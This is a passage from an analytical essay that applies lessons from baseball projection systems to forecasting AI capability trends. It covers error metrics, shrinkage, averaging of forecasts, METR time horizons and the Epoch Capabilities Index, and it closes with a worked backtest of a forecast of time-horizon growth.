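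Rescaling suits a general manager choosing between two players, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change the choice. The case for it is much weaker in AI, where people usually want to forecast the overall level of performance. A forecaster who ranks next year's models correctly but misjudges how good they all are has failed at the main task. Baseball's published scores mostly leave out errors in the overall level.

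### RMSE or correlation

Reviewers also disagree about the spread of the forecasts. Correlation measures how closely forecasts and results follow a straight line, and its square, R², is the share of the variation in results that the best-fitting line explains. Neither changes if someone adds the same amount to every forecast or multiplies every forecast by the same positive number.

Suppose three hitters finish at .300, .320 and .340. One system forecasts .310, .320 and .330, and another forecasts .260, .320 and .380. Both sets of forecasts have a correlation of 1 with the results, but the first has an RMSE of about 8 points and the second about 33.

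In FanGraphs' *2014 Projection Review (Updated)*, Will Larson ranked systems' 2014 projections by RMSE and R², using 141 hitters and 70 pitchers. Marcel came 2nd by RMSE and 16th by R², while the fans came 19th and 10th. Larson did not rescale the forecasts before computing RMSE, so the fans' optimism hurt their ranking on that measure, and Marcel's accuracy about the league as a whole helped its ranking. In FanGraphs' *Evaluating 2013 Projections*, he said he prefers R² because it removes average bias and is more useful for ranking players, which is what matters in fantasy baseball.

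Tango objected to R² in the comments on Meyer's article. He accepted shifting forecasts to a common average but not changing their spread. If one system forecasts a range from .280 to .380 and another from .230 to .430, their forecasts imply different gaps in ability between hitters, and he thought reviewers should judge each system on the spread it forecast. Another commenter, Blue, replied that a simple conversion can perfect forecasts that correlate perfectly with the results but are on the wrong scale, while no conversion can fix a system that ranks players badly, even if its RMSE is modest.

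Blue is right that R² can reveal useful information in a badly scaled forecast. But R² measures the forecast after rescaling it to fit the season's results, which nobody has in the spring. A forecaster could estimate the rescaling from earlier years, but should then publish the rescaled forecasts and have those scored. R² is also nearly useless for testing shrinkage. If every player has the same number of plate appearances, pulling all the averages 50 percent of the way to the mean leaves the correlation unchanged, even when it greatly reduces the error. Tango's position is better for judging numbers that people will use as published.

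RMSE also has a weakness. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) warns that a system whose forecasts vary too little can achieve a lower RMSE without having more skill, and recommends looking at both measures. In Meyer's data, the ranking of the close competitors depended on the measure. The average of the five systems had the lowest mean absolute error, about .0270, but its R² of .318 was second to ZiPS's .330. Marcel was last on both, with an R² of .240.

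### Fans and other human forecasters

The fans' poor scores come partly from optimism. FanGraphs' *The Fans Versus The Algorithms* reports that its readers overestimated players' total value by about 20 percent a year. After scaling the fans' 2013 forecasts down to Steamer's total, the article found that the two largely agreed on players aged 25 to 33, but that the fans were still more optimistic about younger players and more pessimistic about older ones. The fans put players aged 24 or under at 3.0 wins per 600 plate appearances, against Steamer's 2.6, and players 34 or older at 2.1, against 2.4.

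The article concluded that enthusiasm for prospects had gone too far. Several readers pointed out that it hadn't checked past forecasts to see who was right about young players, and suggested that fans might be better at spotting exceptional ones. The comparison can't rule that out, because it measures disagreement with Steamer, not forecast error.

Other evidence suggests that human forecasts contain information that formulas miss. FanGraphs' *Comparing 2010 Hitter Forecasts Part 2* compared forecasts from three statistical systems (ZiPS, Marcel and CHONE), the fans, and the sports sites ESPN and CBS. It used encompassing tests, which show whether a forecast still helps predict the results once the others are known. After a correction for bias, the six were about equally accurate on average, and the forecasts from the fans and Marcel contained the most useful information that the others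 lacked.

For pitchers in the same season, FanGraphs' *Comparing 2010 Pitcher Forecasts* found ESPN's forecasts the most accurate. The fans' forecasts were highly biased but added a lot of information that the others lacked, while the mechanical systems mostly did badly. These results cover only one season, and a reader who tested the 2012 pitcher forecasts reported that Steamer was far more accurate than the fans. Human forecasts seem worth including once corrected for bias, though they have not consistently beaten the mechanical systems.

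### The record since 2024

In FanGraphs' *2024 Projection Review*, Jeff Zimmerman tested more than a dozen systems, including several that charge for access, on the 2024 season. For batting average, the simple average of the systems' projections was the most accurate, with an RMSE of .0388, compared with .0395 for the best single system, .0413 for Steamer and .0420 for Marcel. For home runs per plate appearance, the average of the systems ranked second. Marcel's RMSE was .0198, slightly lower than the .0200 for both Steamer and ZiPS.

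Marcel did even better on home run totals, with an RMSE of 12.0 against 12.7 for the average and 14.1 for Steamer, because its playing-time formula was more accurate than nearly all the others. The other systems projected too much playing time, particularly for prospects and players with recent injuries. From 2021 to 2024, Steamer's forecasts were too high by an average of 46 plate appearances for hitters whom Marcel's formula put at 350 to 525. Zimmerman called it "a little embarrassing" that such a simple formula had won. Forecasters who know a player's role tend to imagine a healthy season, while Marcel's formula accounts for the usual interruptions.

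For 2025, Rosenblum found that the average of OOPSY, THE BAT X, Steamer and ZiPS clearly beat each of the four systems for both hitters and pitchers, and it was also the most accurate for rookies. ZiPS was the best single system for hitters and Steamer for pitchers. To measure the gain over giving every player the same forecast, Rosenblum took the square root of the difference between that forecast's squared error and the system's, which came to .0238 for ZiPS's hitter projections. The same calculation for RotoValue's 643 hitters in 2014 gives about .022 for Steamer and .018 for Marcel. The comparison is rough because the samples and the treatment of missing players differ, but 11 years of new data and methods do not seem to have made hitters much more predictable.

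FantasyPros, which ranks systems on the statistics used in fantasy baseball, also ranked averages first and second for 2025. Its own Zeile projections, a plain average of other systems, finished just ahead of ATC, which weights systems by their past accuracy. THE BAT came third of 13, after beating both averages the year before. ZiPS came ninth, although it was the most accurate single system for hitters' wOBA in Rosenblum's review. It was the best at projecting stolen bases and second to last at runs batted in, so its rank depends heavily on which statistics the reviewer counts. FantasyPros did not score Marcel.

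Reviews of the 2026 projections have only started to appear. FanGraphs' *Reviewing 2026 Projection Showdown* (2026), from October, compares the wOBA forecasts of THE BAT X and Steamer. Both are elaborate systems, so the comparison doesn't show how Marcel or a broad average would have done.

Averages are accurate because some of the systems' errors cancel. Averaging can't remove the error from luck, which affects every forecast of a player equally, and it helps little where systems already agree. theScore's *OOPSY! Baseball's newest* shows nearly uniform 2025 forecasts for the star hitter Aaron Judge from the systems other than OOPSY. An average can also be less accurate than its best member, as it was in Druschel's review of 2015, where Steamer beat it, but nobody knows before the season which system will be best.

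### What to test on AI

Three results from this record could carry over to AI forecasting. The most important is that a few simple steps produce most of the achievable gain, although their share falls from about 90 percent to about two-thirds when the gain is measured against a better benchmark. Tests of AI forecasts should therefore include a sensible baseline as well as a naive one. Otherwise, an elaborate method may get credit for beating a baseline too poor to use.

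Extra information also helps most when a player's record is short, though the evidence for this is weaker, given how Marcel did with rookies in 2015. If the pattern holds for AI, detailed models and expert knowledge should add more on a new benchmark with few results than on a measure with years of history.

In most years, averages of several projection systems have beaten nearly all of the individual systems. Those systems use different methods and make partly independent errors, so AI forecasters who all extend the same trend may gain much less from averaging.

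## Choosing an AI measure and cleaning its history

Baseball's major leagues record every plate appearance under rules that seldom change much, and most reviewers agree on wOBA as the statistic for judging projections. An AI forecaster has to choose a statistic and then check that its older values are comparable with its newer ones. The main candidates are scores on a single benchmark, METR's time horizon, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organization Epoch AI.

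### Benchmark scores and time horizons

A benchmark score is the easiest of these to collect, and a forecast of it is easy to check. But the score is informative only within a limited range. On a test with four answer choices, random guessing earns 25 percent, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years, which leaves little history to extrapolate from.

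METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI performance in terms of how long tasks take people. It times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) According to Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

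An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 82 percent of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40 percent at 24-hour tasks. Because the slope is so gentle, the 80 percent time horizon is only about 70 minutes.

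A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

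A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. Thomas Kwa of METR reports in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

### How the capability index works

The ECI is the regularly updated version of the capability score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on a different scale. It assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

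score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model scores near zero when its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50 percent when the two are equal, and near 100 percent when its capability is far above. The slope determines how many points of capability it takes to go from near zero to near 100 percent.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. For a model with a capability of 150, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.37, on WeirdML and 0.97 on ARC-AGI, so the expected scores are 59 and 72 percent. For a model with a capability of 140, they are 39 and 25 percent. The same ten-point increase in capability therefore raises the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

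Epoch AI has only the scores, so it estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. Solving the formula for capability shows how each score affects the estimate. A model that scores 80 percent on ARC-AGI should have a capability of 145.4 + ln(4)/0.21, or 152. If it also scores 60 percent on WeirdML, that score alone implies a capability of 150.5, and the estimate would fall between the two.

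The index's main advantage is that it can compare two models that haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models link them. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. But the index uses each benchmark's average score, not the results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would double its weight.

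The scale is also arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model. New results can shift the scores of old models, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Tests of a forecasting method on past data should therefore use the index as it stood when each forecast would have been made.

### Do the units mean the same thing everywhere?

In baseball, a ten-point rise in wOBA is worth about five extra runs over 600 plate appearances, whether the hitter goes from .300 to .310 or from .380 to .390, because the weights in wOBA are already in runs, which decide games.

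Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Fithian cites, argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. He starts with the example of a mathematics exam on which one student gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four. The first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that he is 50 percent better. A score can rank people correctly without measuring the distances between them, and claims about the speed of progress depend on those distances.

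Suppose the best model's index score rises from 140 to 145 in one half-year and to 150 in the next. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so the horizon might go from one hour to two and then to four. The same models would then show steady progress on the index but acceleration on the time horizon, which rises by one hour and then by two.

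Lewis objects to each scale for different reasons. The distances between index scores depend on the assumed S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the data about as well. The set of benchmarks also keeps changing. He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at which newer models excel. He suspects these changes explain part of the speed-up the index shows from 2024.

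He objects to time horizons, arguing that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for them, so exponential growth in the horizon may reflect how humans solve problems more than how fast AI improves. He also questions treating capability as proportional to minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so by that measure a single upgrade added more capability than the whole previous history of AI.

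The choice of scale already matters for one prominent claim. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI had roughly doubled. If five index points are one doubling of the horizon, going from 10 points a year to 20 halves the doubling time. The change is much larger when measured in hours, because a model that starts at one hour would gain 15 hours in a year instead of three.

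It is hard to tell a real speed-up from a change in the measure. Epoch AI, for example, found acceleration on three measures but none on WeirdML. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted in training, so the result could reflect either a real but narrow speed-up or the problem Lewis suspects with the tests. WeirdML can't show which explanation is right because it has only about a year of data from before the newer reasoning models.

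The best defense of time horizons is that their unit exists outside the test. An index score of 160 only has meaning relative to other models, but an employer can recognize and price a task that takes a professional 40 hours. A forecast in hours is therefore meaningful even if successive doublings are unequal steps in difficulty. Fithian and Nguyen call this anchoring and propose two checks on it. Human time should predict which tasks AI models fail, and multiplying that time by the same factor should increase difficulty by a similar amount.

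METR's software tasks pass the first check well overall. They fail the second between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are nearly equally hard for AI regardless of length. Fithian and Nguyen found that allowing for this flat stretch improved predictions on held-out tasks by all 12 measures they tried. They also estimated each model's general ability without using hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = .996). This gives Lewis some support, because it suggests that the published horizons are partly another ability score expressed in hours.

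His argument is strongest against statements such as "AI is improving twice as fast." It is weaker against a forecast that a model will reach a 40-hour horizon by a certain date, because that forecast will be right or wrong whichever scale is used. But the forecaster still has to extend a trend line to get the date, and a line fitted to index scores gives a different date from one fitted to hours.

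For forecasts about software work, the best main series to extrapolate is probably the logarithm of the time horizon. The index is a useful check because it covers many more models and subjects. In the 2025 paper, the index explained 85 percent of the variation in log horizons. The paper's conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, reasonably close to METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two measures share some weaknesses.

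### Keep the test, tools and budget constant

METR has changed its test more than once. The first version had 170 tasks and the second has 228, with 155 in common, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Because the two versions share so many tasks, a similar trend on both does not independently confirm the result. The November 2026 update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). To join an old series to a new one, a forecaster needs models with results on both versions and should check whether the ratio between each model's two time horizons is the same for weak models as for strong ones.

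Analysts also revise their methods without changing the tasks. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the curves too shallow, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent fall is about a third of a doubling, or two months of progress if horizons double every six months. Anyone who had recorded each figure when it was published, and kept adding new ones after the correction, would have seen a false slowdown. Downloading the whole series again at every update avoids this.

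Tools are harder to hold constant. An AI model needs software, called a scaffold, that lets it run programs and manages its steps. METR chooses a scaffold for each model by testing on a small separate set of tasks, then checks that the model had enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Epoch AI relies partly on outside results, whose scaffolds may differ from model to model. Its list identifies models by setting as well as name. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 appears with a "thinking" allowance of 32,000 tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 59,000.

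One reasonable approach is to fix the tools and the budget, which isolates improvement in the models. Another is to use the best available setup at each date, which is closer to what customers get but includes growth in spending that may not continue. A series that drifts from one approach to the other is hard to interpret.

### The error in Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours

Cotra raised her forecast because of Opus 4.6. METR's interval for that model, 5.3 to 66 hours, runs from 1.2 doublings below the estimate to 2.5 above it. The whole interval covers about 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run pace of somewhat less than two doublings a year.

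METR gets such intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The result varied so much for Opus 4.6 because the test had few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so there was little data on the task length at which the model starts to fail. METR later added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

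In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry of METR (2026) recalculated the estimate under several other reasonable assumptions.

| Change to the method | 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use the same slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
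| Use only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only tasks that are not public and correct for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Surprisingly, giving the model more successes lowers its horizon in the second row. The curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so the fit can accommodate a few only by becoming shallower everywhere, which delays the point where it crosses 50 percent. Removing those failures therefore makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. Using the same slope for all models also predicted held-out results best of the methods Barry compared, so there is a good case for the lower figure of about eight hours.

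Every row lies inside the published interval, though the last one only barely. But all of them are below the central estimate of 12 hours, so a forecaster who starts from that estimate will probably start too high.

Errors in the task lengths add further uncertainty that METR's interval doesn't include. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest estimates are therefore likely to be too high, because an upward error can move a task to the top of the list.

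Other corrections raise the horizon. METR ignores the time people spent on failed attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting those attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because such an error would move all horizons together, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation in the same analysis, so the growth rate is much better known than the level.

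The difference between two models' horizons is known somewhat more precisely than either horizon, because both models face the same tasks and their estimates share much of the error. A forecaster should record an uncertainty interval with each estimate, preferably in doublings, and give imprecise estimates less weight when fitting a trend.

The index has errors of its own. One list from Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. That interval is six points wide, or more than one doubling of the time horizon at five points per doubling. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150 to define the scale, not because anyone has measured it perfectly.

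### Tests that developers train for

Much recent training rewards a model for answers that a computer can check, so any test with automatic scoring can double as training material. Kwa thinks it is hard to design such tasks without overestimating how well models do on real work. For example, according to Newsroom America's summary of METR's November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

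Direct training on the test questions is the easier problem to look for. Removing the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent. Barry's explanation, that a few tasks can move the estimate a long way, seems more likely than training on those tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of tasks about optimizing machine-learning code, and Opus 4.6 also does well on that kind of work elsewhere. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them.

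Developers also specialize. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Developers may publish only their most flattering results. To limit that bias, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards.

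A targeted benchmark can still be useful because the gains on it may be real, but those gains may be weak evidence of progress on other tasks. It helps to record whether developers advertise their scores on each benchmark and whether its questions are public, and to keep at least one series that developers have paid less attention to.

### Why record scores are too high

News about AI concentrates on records. In June 2026, for example, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. With errors of about three points in either direction, like those for Opus 4.5, a one-point lead is almost meaningless. A record score is also likely to be too high because, like a batting title, it usually reflects some luck as well as ability.

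Suppose five models all have a true index score of 150, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will average 152.3, and with ten models it will average 153.1. In either case, the record would appear to have advanced by about half a doubling in the time horizon, even though nobody has made progress.

Real models differ in ability, so a record score is usually due partly to ability. The shrinkage formula gives a rough correction. If true scores among the leading models also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, and a model that scores six points above its rivals' average is probably about three points better. Errors that all the models share, such as a task with the wrong human time, don't help one model beat another, so the inflation will be smaller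 than in the example if some of the error is shared.

Many trend lines, including the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use only record-setting models. Record scores tend to be too high because measurement error helps determine which model sets the record. A constant excess would not change the slope, but the excess grows with the number of competitors, which makes the slope too steep. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of two equally capable models scores 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of ten scores 3.1 points too high. A field that expands from two models to ten therefore adds two points of false growth. Tests that become noisier over time also steepen the slope, and METR's estimates did become noisier as models outgrew its tasks. Using the latest main model from each leading developer, whether or not it set a record, removes most of this bias,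 provided that the forecaster chooses the developers before looking at the scores.

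## Weighting recent progress and shrinking the growth rate

Marcel gives recent seasons more weight than older ones, then adds 1,200 plate appearances of league-average batting. An AI forecaster can copy the first step fairly directly by giving recent progress more weight. The second step is harder to copy because AI has no obvious equivalent of a league average.

### What to shrink

Using the average AI model as the league average leads to an absurd forecast. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the average model has a time horizon of one hour, and the forecaster shrinks with a reliability of .87, as Marcel did for Beltrán's home run rate. Shrinking on a logarithmic scale gives 8.7 hours. As a forecast of next year's best model, that would mean a shorter time horizon than this year's, even though the 12-hour model would still be available.

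A baseball projection is about the same hitter a year later, when he will be older and his luck will be different, whereas an AI forecast is usually about whichever model is best at some later date. Developers seldom replace a model with a worse one, so the best available ability hardly ever falls. But if luck helped a model reach 12 hours, retesting it would probably give a lower measurement.

It therefore makes sense to shrink a new model's score toward what the trend predicted for its release date. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to Cotra. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, so a doubling time of four months would predict about 7.5 hours for Opus 4.6. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, then revised this to 12 after correcting its curve fitting. The 95 percent interval of 5.3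 to 66 hours implies a standard error of about 0.93 doublings.

If the true horizons of new models vary around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the reliability of the new score is 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.93²), or .22, and the shrunk estimate is 8.3 hours. If the standard deviation is a full doubling, the estimate is 9.6 hours. METR's Alexander Barry got a similar answer, 8 hours 20 minutes, by assuming the same slope for every model's success curve.

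There was other evidence that the 12-hour figure was too high. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the speed of the trend, noticed that the model's 50 percent horizon had jumped, but its 80 percent horizon lay close to the straight line through earlier models. One suggested that noise had raised the 50 percent figure, and another replied that some METR staff thought so too.

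### A formula for the growth rate

An error in the growth rate makes a forecast less accurate than an error in one model's score does, because it compounds. If the estimated rate is too high by one doubling a year, the forecast will be twice the correct figure after one year and four times after two.

It is easiest to work in doublings per year, which is 12 divided by the doubling time in months. The formula has the same form as the one for a hitter's rate:

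g* = w·g + (1 − w)·G, with w = t²/(t² + v)

Here g is the recent growth rate, G is the reference rate to shrink toward, and g* is the shrunken rate. v is the variance of the error in g, and t² is the variance of true growth rates around G.

The forecaster gets g by fitting a line to the logarithms of the models' horizons. If the horizons vary around the line with a standard deviation of σ doublings, and x is a model's release date in years, then

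v = σ²/Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average release date and the sum runs over all the models. For six models at even intervals over one year, the sum is 0.7. With σ at half a doubling, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.6 doublings a year. A measured rate of three doublings a year would then have a 95 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.2, which is a doubling time anywhere between 2.9 and 6.6 months.

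Using twelve models over two years would sharply reduce the standard error, to 0.23, because there are more models and they are further apart in time. But the extra year may reflect a pace of progress that no longer applies, just as an older season reflects an ability that a hitter no longer has.

Choosing a period is a crude form of recency weighting, with full weight inside the period and none outside it. A forecaster could instead reduce the weight gradually with age. Both methods favor recent data, which are often the least complete and least precise. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and the list has no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Its estimates for other recent models are very imprecise.

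The forecaster should divide each model's recency weight by the variance of its distance from the trend, including measurement error. If true horizons vary around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, an estimate with a standard error of 0.93 doublings should count a little more than a third as much as an equally recent one with a standard error of 0.4.

Nobody has good evidence on how steep the recency weights should be for AI progress. Tango could fit the 5/4/3 weights to the records of many hitters, but METR's series since 2019 contains about seven yearly growth rates, and the early ones are based on few models.

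### The long-run rate or similar benchmarks

One candidate for G is the measure's own long-run growth rate, which for METR's time horizon was about 1.7 doublings a year in March 2025. It uses the same kind of task and the same scale as the recent rate, so it needs no conversion. It also covers several years, including slow ones, which helps guard against mistaking a brief burst of progress for a lasting change.

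However, equal growth in the horizon may not mean equal progress at different times. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, within the 2-to-30-minute range where Fithian and Nguyen found that task length hardly matters. Models could therefore double their horizon several times within that range with little improvement. By March 2025 the best model was past that range, which was a reason to expect slower growth. The horizon kept growing quickly anyway, so improvement in AI's underlying ability may have sped up by more than the doubling times suggest.

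The other candidate is the growth rate of similar benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks. For most of them, METR had only each model's overall score. It assumed that success fell with task length at the average rate for its own tasks, then found the horizon that would produce that score. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the results were always within a factor of two of those from the usual method and mostly within 25 percent.

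| Type of work | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 2 to 6 months | 2 to 6 |
| METR's own software and research tasks, since 2024 | about 4 months | about 3 |
| Operating a computer | similar to software | similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving | about 20 months | about 0.6 |

Time horizons were far shorter for operating a computer than for software, and METR put computer use about two years behind. But the two grew at similar rates, so one benchmark can be a useful guide to another's growth rate even when their levels are very different.

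As in baseball, the forecaster has to decide what belongs in the comparison group. Mathematics and science questions seem reasonable comparisons for METR's software tasks, because they are mostly text and a computer can check the answers. Driving is a much weaker comparison. The reference rate is about three doublings a year without driving and lower with it, so the forecaster should choose the group before seeing how that choice affects the forecast.

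The group's rate is probably too high. METR notes that people may create benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would leave out slower areas. Gaps in the records also exaggerate growth. The earliest model on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench was Claude 3 Haiku, but the larger Claude 3 Opus would probably have scored much higher, so the trend line starts too low and rises too steeply. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not focused their training on tests without external tools.

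The two reference rates guard against different errors. If progress was as fast on similar benchmarks as on METR's, the recent pace was probably not a quirk of METR's tasks. But these benchmarks mostly tested the same models in the same years, so their agreement doesn't help much in judging whether the pace will last. A long history is more useful for that, if the conditions behind it still hold.

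A forecaster who is unsure can use a reference rate between 1.7 and 3 doublings a year. The midpoint is about 2.4, or a doubling time of five months.

### How METR's estimate changed

METR's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 in under two years, but the published figures cover different periods and tasks.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
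| March 2025 | from 2024 | 3 to 5 months |
| August 2025 | 2024 only | about 6 months |
| August 2025 | 2025 so far | about 4.4 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | about 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | 2025 only | about 3 months |
| November 2026 | update with new, longer tasks | about 3.6 months |

The August 2025 figures come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), which gives doubling times of 185 days for 2024, 135 days for 2025 and 210 days historically. The other figures are METR's. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's early suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points.

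Much of the fall from 7 months to 4.3 comes from leaving out the years before 2023, so it doesn't mean that the pace of progress jumped between March 2025 and January 2026. In August 2025, a forecaster could have quoted 4.4, 6 or 7 months from the same test, depending on the period they chose.

Estimates of the doubling time for single years are also unreliable. For 2024, they range from three months to six, or from 16-fold growth in a year to fourfold. For 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated 4.4 months in August, and METR estimated about three months the following January, using more models and a revised set of tasks.

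*How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons in 2025. A success rate of 50 percent on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.9 doublings of the horizon at the average slope of METR's curves. METR's growth rates are more reliable than this suggests, because METR also uses shorter and longer tasks and because models that attempt the same tasks share some of the error. Still, a few unrepresentative tasks could have changed the growth rates noticeably.

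The speed-up relative to the long-run trend looks real. After correcting its curve fitting, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95 percent interval from 104 to 158, according to Metavert. The long-run doubling time of seven months, or about 213 days, is well outside that interval. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is inside it, so the change from 4.3 months to 3.6 is weak evidence of further acceleration.

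### A forecast from March 2025

Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 wants to predict the longest time horizon in November 2026, 20 months later. The best model METR has tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a horizon of 59 minutes. The long-run doubling time is seven months, and the forecaster assumes a recent doubling time of four months.

Over 20 months, a one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months doubles about 2.9 times and reaches about 7 hours. If it doubles every four months, it doubles five times and reaches 32 hours.

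If the forecast weights the two rates equally, w is one half. The growth rates are 12/7 and 12/4, or 1.71 and 3 doublings a year, which average 2.36. That is a doubling time of 5.1 months, which gives a horizon of about 15 hours. Averaging the doubling times instead would give 5.5 months and about 12 hours, because it weights the slower rate more heavily.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

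| Forecast | Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Error against 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 7 months | 7 hours | 1.9 doublings too low |
| Equal weights | 5.1 months | 15 hours | 0.8 doublings too low |
| Recent rate | 4 months | 32 hours | 0.2 doublings too high |

The recent growth rate gave the best forecast, and shrinking it halfway toward the long-run rate made the forecast worse. Shrinking it toward the rate on similar benchmarks would have made little difference, since that rate was also about three doublings a year. But METR published that comparison in July 2025, so a fair backtest can use only the scores available in March.

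### Can 27 hours be compared with one hour?

METR measured the two horizons on different tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the first estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and even the larger set METR introduced in January 2026 was nearly saturated a month later. METR therefore needed new tasks to measure a 27-hour horizon.

The published numbers also don't quite match. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At the reported 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a fitted trend doesn't have to pass through its first and last points and may cover a different period. But because of the mismatch, a forecaster shouldn't apply the new growth rate to the old starting point.

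Small differences between the tests could change which forecast is more accurate. On a logarithmic scale, 22 hours is midway between the equal-weighting forecast of 15 hours and the forecast of 32 hours. If the new test gives horizons more than about 22 percent longer than the old one would for the same models, the equivalent result on the old test is below 22 hours and equal weighting is more accurate. The long-run forecast would beat equal weighting only if that equivalent result were below about 10.5 hours.

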